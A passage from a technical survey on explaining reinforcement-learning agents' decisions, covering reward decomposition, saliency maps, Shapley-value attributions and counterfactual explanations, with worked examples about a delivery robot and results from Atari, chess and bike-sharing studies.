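They also tried the method on Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires a rocket's engines to land it. The reward includes a bonus for landing safely, penalties for crashing and using fuel, and shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning (such as rewards for slowing down or getting closer to the pad). Near the pad, the explanations consisted almost entirely of shaping rewards, and Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that the crash penalty hardly influences the agent's decisions. That may be right, but the RDX compares one action with another and assumes that the agent acts normally afterwards. A competent agent recovers from one bad move,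 so the crash penalty could cancel out of the comparison even if the agent learned to fly carefully because of it.

In an HRA agent, some outputs for pure penalties had large positive values, which is impossible for a correct estimate. A single total would have hidden this error, which Juozapaitis and colleagues traced to Adam. Its adaptive steps can produce small positive values early in training, which later updates amplify.

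### Training the critic with the agent or afterwards

Heuillet and colleagues class reward decomposition as a transparent method, not a post-hoc one, because the agent learns the explanation together with the policy. In that version, the values for each reward type add up to the values the agent uses to choose actions. However, the team has to name the reward types in advance and change the training code.

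A team can also freeze the finished policy and fit a split critic to it. The update is the same, except that the next action comes from the frozen policy rather than the critic's own maximum. The data must include actions that the policy avoids, which have to come from a simulator or early training records.

The fitted critic estimates what the policy's actions really lead to, which can differ from the original critic's estimates that shaped the policy. Suppose that, by bad luck, a robot fell on 3 of its first 20 short trips on dry floors, and training stopped there. Its critic would value Short at 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 − 2 = 3.5, less than the 5 for Long on a full battery, so the robot would take the long way even when the floor was dry. A critic fitted later on plenty of data would give Short its true value of 6.5. The original critic's differences (Long minus Short) are +1.5 for delivery,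 −3 for time and +3 for damage, a total of +1.5 in favour of Long. The fitted critic's are +0.5, −3 and +1, a total of −1.5. These correctly show that taking the long way is a mistake, but they don't explain why the robot does it.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, found something similar in blackjack. They trained an agent on a small, fixed set of experience, and it stopped drawing cards too early. Alongside the agent's action values, they had trained a "belief map", which estimates how often the agent will visit each later state. The map showed that the agent overestimated its chance of going bust. Simulating the agent's games would have shown what usually happens after a draw, but not this overestimate.

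They also prove that nobody can recover such expectations from action values alone. In their example, two different routes both end in a reward of 2, so a value of 2 doesn't show which route the agent expects to take. An analyst can still run the policy and watch, but this reveals outcomes, not what the agent had learned to expect. Belief maps also have a weakness. Multiplying the map by the rewards gives exactly the action values with tables that start at zero, but this isn't guaranteed with neural networks.

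If a team can't train a split critic with the agent, it should at least save the original critic. An analyst can then add up the fitted parts and compare the sum with the original critic's value for the same action. For the unlucky robot, the difference between 6.5 and 3.5 would be a clear sign that the fitted parts don't explain the choice.

### Splitting predicted reward by time

An action value also doesn't show when the rewards will arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. These values are close even though flying up brings a single reward after a wait and flying down brings smaller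 rewards steadily along the way.

Their critic has N + 1 outputs for each action. The first N predict the discounted reward at each of the next N steps, and the last covers everything after that, so they add up to the ordinary action value. Each output learns from the one before it, evaluated one step later, because the reward three steps from now is the reward two steps from the next state. Training only on the sum didn't produce the right split, so they had to compare every output with its own target. For long tasks, one output can cover several steps, so 30 steps need only 6 outputs if each covers five.

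The method can start from a finished agent, but it trains a new one. Towers and colleagues trained successors to imitate DQN agents for three Atari games, first for 1 million steps on stored experience and then for 4 million steps of play. The successors scored about as well as the originals (399 against 387 in Breakout, for instance), and their total values were also close. Training ran about 10% slower. However, the explanations describe the successor, and the original network might have divided its reward over time differently even though the totals are close.

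In Seaquest, a submarine game, the predicted rewards for firing now and for doing nothing differed by an early spike in favour of firing and a later one in favour of waiting, then became equal. This showed that waiting would only delay the reward, which couldn't have been learned from a small gap between the two action values.

A prediction split only by time step can still combine gains and losses in one number. For the robot's short route on a wet floor, the prediction is −1 for the first step and −3 for the second. The −3 is the sum of +6 for delivery, −8 for damage and −1 for the step itself. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split predictions by both time step and reward type. Their method learns the predictions for a given policy from recorded transitions, without retraining the policy or running a simulator.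 It can also predict the probability of an event, such as a fall, at each step.

Any such prediction covers a finite number of steps, H. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, the discounted rewards beyond H steps can add up to as much as γᴴ/(1 − γ) in magnitude. With γ = 0.99, that limit is about 37 after 100 steps and still 0.66 after 500, so a chart of the next 100 steps may leave out a large part of what the agent is working towards.

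Kim and colleagues get both splits by simulating the future from the chosen state and action and applying the rewritten reward code at each step. This method needs a simulator but no new critic. Like any analysis based on simulation, it would not reveal a false expectation such as the blackjack agent's.

### Influence predictors trained beside the policy

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate model for each source of reward while the agent learns. These influence predictors learn from the agent's transitions but never choose its actions, so they work with any training algorithm whose transitions the team can observe. In the simplest version, each predictor moves towards

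U_c(s, a) → |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from source c and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The absolute value turns a penalty into a measure of strength, so the predictor for a staircase gives high values near the stairs. When a user asks why the agent went down instead of up, the system simulates both paths and compares the average influences along them. The answer might be that the upper path runs close to the stairs.

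Because of the maximum, the staircase predictor estimates how soon the agent could reach the stairs if it headed for them, even if the trained policy never would, so an influence is not an expected penalty. In the grid-world experiment, the predictors' discount factor was 0.5, so each extra step halved a source's influence. Influences can be used to tell someone which dangers lie near a path, but they can't be added up like the parts of a split critic to show why one action scored highest.

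The influences' agreement with the policy fits this reading. In the grid world, the action with the highest positive minus negative influence matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the influences reached 76%. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was strong. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also found that in Crafter, a richer game, the combined value from 15 predictors trained in a different way was within about 3% of the agent's own estimate, but they measured this on nine runs of one agent on one map.

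Since the predictors don't affect what the agent does, a team with a complete training log could also train them later on the same transitions.

### When the reward has no named parts

All the methods that split by reward type need parts that a person can name and that add up to the reward. Clipping the total to between −1 and 1 can break this sum. For example, if one step brings +10 and −1, the clipped total is 1, but the clipped parts add up to 0. The parts also need to be specific enough for the explanation. If the robot's team logs falls and strandings together as "damage", its explanations can't separate the risk of a slippery floor from that of an empty battery. Splitting by reward type also can't show whether the robot responded to the floor or to the lamp, because both occur with the same rewards.

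A learned reward model may give each answer a single score that doesn't separate qualities such as accuracy and politeness. The team could train a separate scorer for each quality and add up the scores, but it would have to do this before training the agent, and the explanation would be only as good as the scorers. The team could still split the reward by time step without naming its parts, but this split adds very little when the score arrives only once, at the end of an answer.

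## Attributing one decision to parts of the observation

An attribution scores each part of an observation by how much it contributed to one of the agent's outputs. It is the usual answer to "Why did the agent take this action?" Most attribution methods hide or alter part of the observation and measure how much the output changes. The designer has to decide which output to measure, what to put in place of the hidden part, and how to divide the observation into parts. Software packages have defaults for all three, but these defaults affect the scores. For the delivery robot, changing only the substitute for a hidden reading reverses the ranking of the floor and the battery.

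### Blurring part of the screen

An Atari agent observes a screen of pixels, so the natural thing to hide is a small patch. A grey square would hide it, but the square brings in edges and a colour that weren't in the game, and the network may react to those. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred the patch instead:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M

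I is the current frame and B is a blurred copy of it. M is a mask whose values are near 1 at the chosen pixel and fade towards 0 further away, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The network therefore receives the blurred copy around the chosen pixel and the original everywhere else. If the ball in Pong is near that pixel, the network can no longer locate it exactly.

Their agents had an actor and a critic, so each patch gets two scores:

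S_actor = ½‖ℓ(I) − ℓ(I′)‖²

S_critic = ½(V(I) − V(I′))²

Here ℓ is the list of logits, which the actor turns into action probabilities. Computing scores for every fifth pixel, horizontally and vertically, in an 80 by 80 frame requires 256 blurred copies of that frame.

The actor's and critic's maps often differ. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien while the agent was lining up a shot, and the critic's map highlighted it once the shot was on its way and a reward was due. In Pong, the agent often won with a shot that its opponent couldn't return. While the agent prepared this shot, the map showed little besides the agent's paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that works because the game's built-in opponent is deterministic.

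To check the method against a known answer, the researchers deliberately trained agents to overfit. They added "hint" pixels at the top of each frame to show a strong expert agent's most probable move, then trained new agents to predict the expert's moves. Control agents had the same training with random hints. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. In all three games, however, the maps highlighted the hints only for the overfitted agents.

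This is good evidence that a blur map can find a shortcut with its own place on the screen. It is weaker evidence about ordinary agents, because these learned by imitation, not from rewards, and the researchers knew where to look. The maps also helped people who didn't know where to look. Of 31 students who compared an overfitted Breakout agent with a control agent, 35.5% judged the control agent more robust after watching plain videos, and 58.1% did after watching videos with maps. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the gain may come from a second viewing.

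Squaring removes the sign, so a patch that discouraged the chosen action can score as high as one that encouraged it. The actor's score also covers all the logits. If a blur raised each of four logits by 1, the score would be 2 even though the action probabilities would not change.

The critic's score measures how much a reading affects the value estimate V, while the actor's measures how much it affects the policy. When the floor is wet and the battery is full, changing either reading makes the robot take the short route. But a dry floor would change V only from 5 to 6.5, while a low battery would change it from 5 to −4. Because the critic's score squares these changes, it is 36 times as high for the battery as for the floor.

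### Scoring one particular action

Explaining one action requires a score that responds only to that action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which White's best move is a bishop move that traps Black's queen and rook. The paper's method hides a piece by removing it from the board. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so a method that measures the change in V or Q marks the queen as important. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, so a method that compares whole policies marks the pawn as important.

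Their alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first converts action values into shares. For the chosen action â,

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

where s′ is the state with the feature hidden. If hiding the queen lowers every Q by the same amount, the shares don't change and Δp is 0. This is the specificity part.

The relevance part deals with the pawn. Hiding it raises another move's value, which lowers the share of â even though the value of â is the same as before. SARFA therefore computes the shares of the other actions among themselves, before and after, and measures how far apart the two sets are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if they are identical. The final score is a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

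K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The penalty for irrelevance can be mild. Suppose three actions have values of 3, 1 and 1, and hiding a feature changes them to 3, 3 and 1. The chosen action's value hasn't changed, so the feature should score low. But Δp is 0.32 and K is 0.75, which gives a score of 0.45, compared with 0.48 without the penalty. With only two actions, as in the robot example, there is just one other action, so D is always 0 and the relevance part has no effect.

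SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the rewards, which makes them hard to compare between agents whose rewards have different scales. For the robot on a wet floor with a full battery, changing the floor reading gives a SARFA score of 0.90 and changing the battery reading gives 1.00. Dividing every reward by 10 would leave the best action in each condition the same, but the scores would fall to 0.40 and 0.53.

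Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players with Elo ratings of 1600 to 2000. Each player received fifteen puzzles, with either no map or one of three kinds of map.

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Blur method's score, with pieces removed | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Change in Q of the chosen move | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

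Players did better with SARFA than with no map, but worse with either of the other two maps, so a designer can't assume that adding a saliency map to a product is harmless. (The paper's text describes the maps based on the change in Q as marginally better than none, which contradicts its figures.)

They also asked three experts to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA agreed with the experts' majority better than the other maps did. Both studies measure whether a map highlights the pieces that matter for the correct move, which is useful for teaching chess. The studies provide less evidence about how an agent decides, especially since the main program in the chess experiments was Stockfish 10, a search program that doesn't learn from rewards.

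Puri and colleagues also note that removing pieces can't reveal that an empty square matters. They had to forbid removals that produce impossible positions, such as a board without a king. They add that hiding one feature at a time ignores how features depend on one another. Other researchers have since compared methods of this family, for instance in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021).

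### What people read into saliency maps

A saliency map shows where changes to the image changed the output, and people then infer from it what the agent has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often anyone tests these inferences. In 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, all from 11 of the papers. All 46 claims treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained what the agent was doing or why. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

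They then tested three such stories themselves. Blurring changes pixels in ways the game never would, so they changed the state of the game and let it draw the new screen. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which researchers can set the position of each object. The agents had learned to play Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The team computed one kind of map from gradients, one from blurring and one from hiding whole objects.

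A well-known story about Breakout is that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. In the original frame, the tunnel was bright on the saliency map. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the tunnel should have stayed bright when the whole wall of bricks moved sideways. Instead, its brightness depended on its position, decreasing as the wall moved left and increasing as it moved right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together didn't preserve the pattern either.

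In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: resetting it to zero now and then, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward fell by different amounts under these changes, but the brightness of the score hardly differed from the original run. For the object-based maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. (The text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, while the paper's appendix gives p-values that make three of the four significant. They are weak in any case.)

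The remaining hypothesis was that enemies in Amidar become brighter on the saliency map as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. This pattern had seemed obvious to people watching the videos, but when the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, brightness was barely correlated with distance (between −0.06 and 0.04 for the five enemies).

Not all of these failures show that the maps were wrong. If the Breakout agent had learned to respond only to a tunnel in one place, an accurate map would change when the tunnel moved, so the map may have been accurate and the explanation drawn from it too general. In Amidar, changing the score did change the agent's play, so the map correctly marked the score as important, but it couldn't show how the agent used the score.

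Atrey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They recommend saliency maps for exploration rather than explanation, and they propose a template for turning a map into a claim that an experiment could refute: these objects are bright, so the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour. One of the three tested claims in their survey is a good example. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from visualisations that a Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside its usual path, and the agent went past without eating it.

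The same experiments are a reason to treat objects as features whenever the designer can identify them. Moving the tunnel 20 pixels to the left, unlike blurring a patch of the image, is a change that could happen in the game and that a person can understand. Identifying objects requires either a simulator with access to the game state or software that recognises them in the image. The robot's sensors already provide named features.

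### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

Hiding features one at a time misses backups. Suppose another version of the robot treats the floor as wet if either the floor sensor or the lamp indicates it. On a wet floor both do, so changing either one alone leaves the route as it was, and each scores zero. Shapley values avoid this by hiding features in every combination. If v(C) is the output when only the features in the set C are known, the Shapley value of feature i among n features is

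φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum is over all sets C that don't contain i. This is the average amount that feature i adds as the features become known one by one, over all possible orders. The values always add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.

Suppose someone asks why the robot prefers Long on a wet floor with a full battery. The output to explain is Q(Long) − Q(Short), which is 9 in this condition. It is −1.5 on a dry floor with a full battery, −16.5 on a dry floor with a low battery, and −6 on a wet floor with a low battery. Leaving the lamp out for now, suppose missing readings are filled in with values from the robot's own trips, where the floor is wet 20% of the time and the battery is low 10% of the time.

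| What is known | Average of Q(Long) − Q(Short) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 × (−1.5) + 0.18 × 9 + 0.08 × (−16.5) + 0.02 × (−6) = −0.9 |
| The floor is wet | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−6) = 7.5 |
| The battery is full | 0.8 × (−1.5) + 0.2 × 9 = 0.6 |
| Both | 9 |

Learning about the floor first raises the average from −0.9 to 7.5, and learning about the floor after the battery raises the average from 0.6 to 9. The increase is 8.4 in both cases, so the floor's Shapley value is 8.4. The battery adds 1.5 in either order, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The two values add up to 9.9, the full difference between −0.9 and 9.

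Now suppose the missing readings come from a simulator that makes every condition equally common. The average with no readings known is −3.75. The floor's value falls to 5.25 and the battery's rises to 7.5, so the battery is now the main reason for the decision, even though the agent and its decision are the same.

Both results are correct. A wet floor raises the preference for Long by 10.5 compared with a dry one, and a full battery raises it by 15 compared with a low one. In this example, each feature's Shapley value is its effect multiplied by the probability that a random draw differs from the actual reading. On the robot's own trips, 80% of floors are dry but only 10% of batteries are low, which gives 10.5 × 0.8 = 8.4 for the floor and 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 for the battery. With uniform draws, both probabilities are one half.

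The baseline therefore works like the foil in a why-question. Sampling from the robot's own trips suits someone who wants to know what was unusual about this trip, and a full battery isn't unusual. Sampling uniformly suits an engineer who wants to know which reading has the larger effect, regardless of how often it varies. Readers need the baseline as well as the scores to know which question the explanation answers.

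### Behaviour, performance and prediction

The output matters as much as the baseline. Beechey and colleagues define v(C) separately for behaviour, outcomes and predictions:

- Behaviour: v(C) = E[π(a | S) | S agrees with s on C], the average probability of the action over states that share the known features.
- Outcome: v(C) = the expected return from s if the agent chooses its action in s with those averaged probabilities and follows its normal policy everywhere else.
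- Prediction: v(C) = E[V(S) | S agrees with s on C], the average predicted return over the same states.

Here are the results for the robot on a wet floor with a full battery.

| Output | Missing readings come from | Nothing known | Both known | Floor | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(Long) − Q(Short) | The robot's own trips | −0.9 | 9 | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| Q(Long) − Q(Short) | Uniform draws | −3.75 | 9 | 5.25 | 7.5 |
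| Probability of Long (behaviour) | The robot's own trips | 0.18 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Return earned (outcome) | The robot's own trips | −2.38 | 5 | 6.84 | 0.54 |
| V (prediction) | The robot's own trips | 6.02 | 5 | −1.56 | 0.54 |

The floor contributes −1.56 to the prediction and +6.84 to the outcome. Learning that the floor is wet lowers the expected return. But a robot that can observe the wet floor avoids the short route, which greatly improves the outcome on this trip. Someone who took −1.56 to mean that the floor reading harms the robot might remove it along with the lamp. Even after retraining, the average return would then fall from 6.02 to 4.94.

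The outcome calculation depends on how an agent would act with some features missing. Beechey and colleagues chose not to retrain the agent without those features, because the new policy would solve a different problem and might not resemble the original. They also rejected a special "missing" value, since an agent that never saw one in training would not have learned what it means. They proved that the averaged policy is the closest to the original, in mean squared error, of all policies that use only the known features.

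The averaged robot imitates the agent, though, and doesn't respond sensibly to missing information. Without any readings, it takes Long at random 18% of the time. A robot trained without readings would always take Short, which returns 4.4 on average against 3.5 for Long. The outcome values therefore measure what the features are worth to this particular policy, which may be more than they would be worth to a policy trained without them.

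Observing a feature can also hurt performance. In a taxi game that Beechey and colleagues analysed, the agent must pick up a passenger before driving to the destination. Before the pick-up, observing the destination had a negative value, because it made an agent that couldn't observe the passenger's location more likely to drive straight to the destination. In a small grid world, the horizontal coordinate contributed more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move. But it also made the worst move more likely, so the two coordinates contributed equally to the return.

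Rachum and colleagues point out that a feature can be central to what happens next and still get a value of zero for the outcome if it doesn't help the agent decide. If the robot could take only the short route, the floor would determine its risk of falling, but observing the floor would have a value of zero.

### Adding the lamp

The robot ignores the lamp, which is on exactly when the floor is wet. Whether an attribution shows that the robot ignores the lamp depends on how the missing readings are drawn. Conditional draws use only combinations that occur with the readings already known. If the lamp is known to be on, every draw has a wet floor, so the lamp reading gives the same information as the floor reading. Whichever is revealed first adds the full 8.4, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over all orders, the floor and the lamp get 4.2 each, and the battery still gets 1.5.

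Independent sampling draws each missing reading without regard to the others. Changing the lamp alone never changes the robot's action values, so the lamp gets 0 and the floor keeps 8.4. But the calculation has to give the agent combinations it has never encountered, such as a wet floor with the lamp off. This causes no problem for this robot, which has a known table of values, but a neural network's output for such an input may be arbitrary. The attribution would then partly describe behaviour that never occurs.

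Researchers disagree about whether conditional or independent draws are better. Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional draws, which measure how much the agent's behaviour depends on the information a feature carries. They acknowledge the argument for independent draws, which is that a feature the model doesn't use always gets zero. Researchers who had earlier applied the standard SHAP package to agents used independent draws, the only kind it offered, and so assumed without discussion that the features were unrelated.

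The choice of method should depend on what someone has to decide. A developer who wants to know whether it is safe to remove the lamp needs independent draws or an actual test. An "impossible" input is sometimes easy to create. Here, the developer can unscrew the bulb, wet the floor and see which way the robot goes. If nobody needs separate scores for the floor and the lamp, the designer can treat them as one feature, "signs of a wet floor", which gets 8.4 under either method.

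### Large observations, memory and continuous actions

Computing exact Shapley values requires a result for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. An observation with 36 features has about 69 billion subsets. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) instead train networks to estimate the values, a method they call FastSVERL.

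One network receives observations with some features masked and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. Since the masked features are missing from its input, its best prediction is the average over their possible values, which is v(C) for behaviour. A separate network learns to output the Shapley values of all features at once. For outcomes, the method needs one more network, which learns to predict the return the agent would earn if it lacked certain features in one chosen state.

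In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to solve exactly, the mean squared error of all three networks fell below 0.01. Networks trained on another network's estimates were less accurate than networks trained on exact values, so errors accumulate from one network to the next. Beechey and Şimşek also found that training the Shapley network on single sampled states, without the masked network, halved the total training time and removed the error that the masked network introduced.

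In a much larger version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training still stabilized after about 1.2 million updates for the masked network and 0.7 million for the Shapley network. The method is therefore computationally feasible at this scale, but its accuracy there is unverified because nobody can compute the exact values for comparison.

FastSVERL can also learn from old experience when the agent can no longer run in its environment. It then weights each record by π(a | s) / π_old(a | s), the probability of the recorded action under the final policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. This weighting reduced the error, but data from the final policy still gave better results. The weighting also requires a team to save the old action probabilities during training, and it can't supply states that the old policies never visited.

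Continuous actions, such as steering angles, need a different output. Beechey and colleagues suggest averaging the action itself, which would be meaningless for discrete moves such as north and west. The average can still mislead for continuous actions. A car that swerves left half the time and right half the time has an average steering angle of straight ahead, though it may never drive straight. Another problem is that numerically small changes in an action can have large effects. Atrey and colleagues collected a claim about a car-racing agent with continuous actions, whose map hardly highlighted the road. Its creators guessed that this was because the difference between no braking and a braking value of 0.3 is numerically small but matters a lot on the track. They didn't test this, but the designer can reduce the risk by measuring actions in units that reflect their consequences.

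Beechey and Şimşek state that their framework extends to continuous actions and to agents with incomplete observations, but their experiments use only discrete actions. They see continuous observations as the harder case. A stored log rarely contains two states with exactly the same speed and position, so typical values for the missing features would have to come from a learned model, whose errors would carry over into the attribution.

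If an agent has memory, past frames may also count as features, but the blur method alters only the current frame. An analyst could blur one patch of an earlier frame, run the network forward through the recorded frames and measure the change in the present action. With 256 patches per frame and 50 past frames, this takes 12,800 runs for a single decision. Hiding whole frames first, then examining patches only in those that affect the action, would take fewer runs.

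Greydanus and colleagues tested memory directly in their own recurrent agents by shrinking the memory vector by 1% at each step and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They warn that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. A score for the whole vector also doesn't identify what the agent remembered. Atrey and colleagues expect repeated interventions on the game state to work poorly with recurrent agents, because the agent can carry the effects of one intervention into the next.

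## Comparing a decision with its alternatives

An attribution can show that the floor and battery readings led the delivery robot to take the long route on a wet floor. It doesn't explain to someone who expected the short route why the robot didn't take it. Researchers give two kinds of answer and call both counterfactual. A counterfactual state is a changed situation in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, the robot would have taken Short on a dry floor. A counterfactual outcome is what would have followed from the other action in the same situation. On this wet floor, taking Short would have led to a fall four times in ten.

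Only counterfactual states make sense for a classifier. If a network labels a photograph "cat", an analyst can look for a similar photograph that it would label "dog". But unlike an agent's action, the label has no consequences to compare with those of an alternative.

### Searching for a state that changes the action

A search for a counterfactual state needs a target action and a way to rank candidates. Searches designed for classifiers usually require the model to give the target output, and they favor candidates that change only a few features by small amounts and could really occur. Plausibility matters most for images, because a network may change its output in response to pixel changes that nobody can see.

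Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, generated such states for Atari agents. Their search looks for

z* = argmin ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | z))

Here z₀ is a compressed copy of the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer, and a′ is the target action. The squared distance keeps z close to the current situation, and the logarithmic term falls as a′ becomes more probable.

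A generator network then draws the new frame from the action probabilities for z* and a 16-number summary of the current frame. The researchers trained this summary to contain as little information as possible about the agent's action, so the generator has to learn how frames vary with the action probabilities to redraw them accurately.

The generator learns from recorded play, so it can pick up anything that accompanies an action, including things that don't influence the agent. If trained on the robot's trips, it would probably produce a frame with the lamp off as well as the floor dry. The search also works on the agent's internal activations rather than the finished image, so an analyst should check that the agent takes the target action when given the new frame.

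Some of the generated frames were impossible, such as one from the submarine game Seaquest that showed two player submarines. Thirty people rated frames of Space Invaders from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97 and generated ones 4.00. Olson and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, but with a gap of almost a full point, that result is weak evidence that people couldn't tell them apart.

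Their other study tested whether generated counterfactual states help people find a fault. The researchers trained a flawed agent by hiding the part of the screen that shows its own ship, but it scored about as well as a normal agent. Thirty people watched both agents play. Before seeing the counterfactual states, 17 of them picked out the flawed agent and none identified the specific flaw. Afterwards, 27 picked out the agent and 60% identified the flaw.

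For each situation, another 30 people instead saw a real frame, the most similar of 25 million recorded frames in which the agent had acted differently. Their correct answers fell from 19 to 14, which could be due to chance but isn't an improvement. The closest real frame often showed a very different scene, with many aliens added or removed.

For the flawed agent, Olson and colleagues doubled the usual value of the setting that makes the generator rely on action probabilities, so the changes would be easier to see. This weakens the comparison between the two agents, because part of the visible difference between their explanations may come from that setting.

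*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) groups states by the action the agent takes in them and trains a generator to translate a state from one group into a state from another. The method needs only a record of states and actions, not access to the agent's network.

### Whether the agent can reach the changed state

Drying the floor and draining the battery both switch the robot from Long to Short. Each changes one reading, so a search that counts changes ranks them equally, but drying the floor is much better advice. It takes a minute with a mop and raises the robot's expected return from 5 to 6.5, whereas draining the battery could take hours and would lower the return to −4.

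Gajcin and Dusparic argued in 2022 that counterfactual explanations have to be redefined for agents. Two states can have similar features and still be many actions apart, and chance events can make the result of a small change uncertain. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions A that leads from the current state to the counterfactual one. Each sequence has three costs:

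- Reachability: R = the number of actions in A.
- Fidelity: F = 1 − the product of the probabilities with which the agent would choose those actions.
- Stochastic certainty: S = 1 − the probability that the agent takes the target action in the state it ends up in.

The search scales R to lie between 0 and 1, looks for the lowest weighted sum αR + βF + γS, and rejects any state in which the agent doesn't take the target action.

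Suppose the robot could wait before setting off, a wet floor had a 30% chance of drying each minute, and a full battery ran low after eight hours. A five-minute wait would produce a dry floor with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, so R would be 5 (before scaling) and S would be 0.17. The search would return waiting for the floor to dry. It would never return waiting for a low battery on a wet floor, because the floor would almost certainly dry during those 480 minutes.

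It would never suggest the mop either, because the robot can't use one. The search covers only what the agent can do, and a user may have different options.

Fidelity penalises long sequences a second time, since five actions with a probability of 0.9 each give F = 0.41. The probabilities come from applying a softmax to the action values. For a DQN, these aren't the agent's real probabilities, and rescaling the rewards changes them, as it does SARFA scores. Gajcin and Dusparic estimated S from ten simulations per candidate. Even if all ten succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

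On two grid games, the method found a counterfactual for 75% and 81% of the questions. In most of the remaining cases, a well-trained agent would never take the target action. The agent took the target action in every state the search returned, compared with 58% and 46% of the states from *GANterfactual-RL*, which was at a disadvantage because it was designed for images.

The benefit to people was smaller. In a study with 121 participants, those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw the other method's. When choosing the better of two agents for a given purpose, they were correct 53% and 59% of the time, respectively, which was not a significant difference. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either method was better than no explanation. Participants also didn't find RACCER's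 explanations significantly more actionable, even though the method was designed to give reachable advice.

*ACTER* (2024) reports a similar result for explanations that show a sequence of actions that would have avoided a failure. Users preferred these explanations to simpler ones but were no better at diagnosing and correcting failures. According to the paper, counterfactuals may make people confident about a system they don't understand.

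### EARL and the bike-sharing test

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a Python library that collects these methods. Self-adaptive systems are programs that change their behaviour as conditions change, such as a program that cools a data centre. EARL gives agents a common interface, so the same explanation code works with different training algorithms, and it includes measures for comparing the results.

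It includes *GANterfactual-RL*, adapted to tables of readings, and three versions of RACCER. The original version uses a tree search, while the other two use an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best action sequences found so far. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, while RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for a different past that would have led to one. For a refused loan applicant, RACCER-Advance would produce "if you raise your income, you will be approved", and RACCER-Rewind would produce "had your income been higher, you would have been approved".

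The test case is a five-station simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. At each step, the agent receives 38 readings and chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and how many to move. The researchers explained 100 decisions, which they chose because the best and worst actions differed a lot in value.

| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Readings changed | Plausible results |
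|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | More than half a day | Under 1 millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | None | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

A result is plausible here if it obeys three rules about station capacity. The RACCER versions always obey these rules because they only visit states the simulator produces. This requires a simulator that can restart from any state, a function the researchers had to add.

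The most worrying results are in the column for changed readings. Even the tree search changes about 12 of the 38 readings on average, and such a list doesn't show which change mattered. The test also counted any different action as a success, so a state where the agent moves six bikes instead of seven would qualify. Gajcin and colleagues ran no user study and suggest using the library for smaller problems and controlled environments for now.

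### Forcing one action

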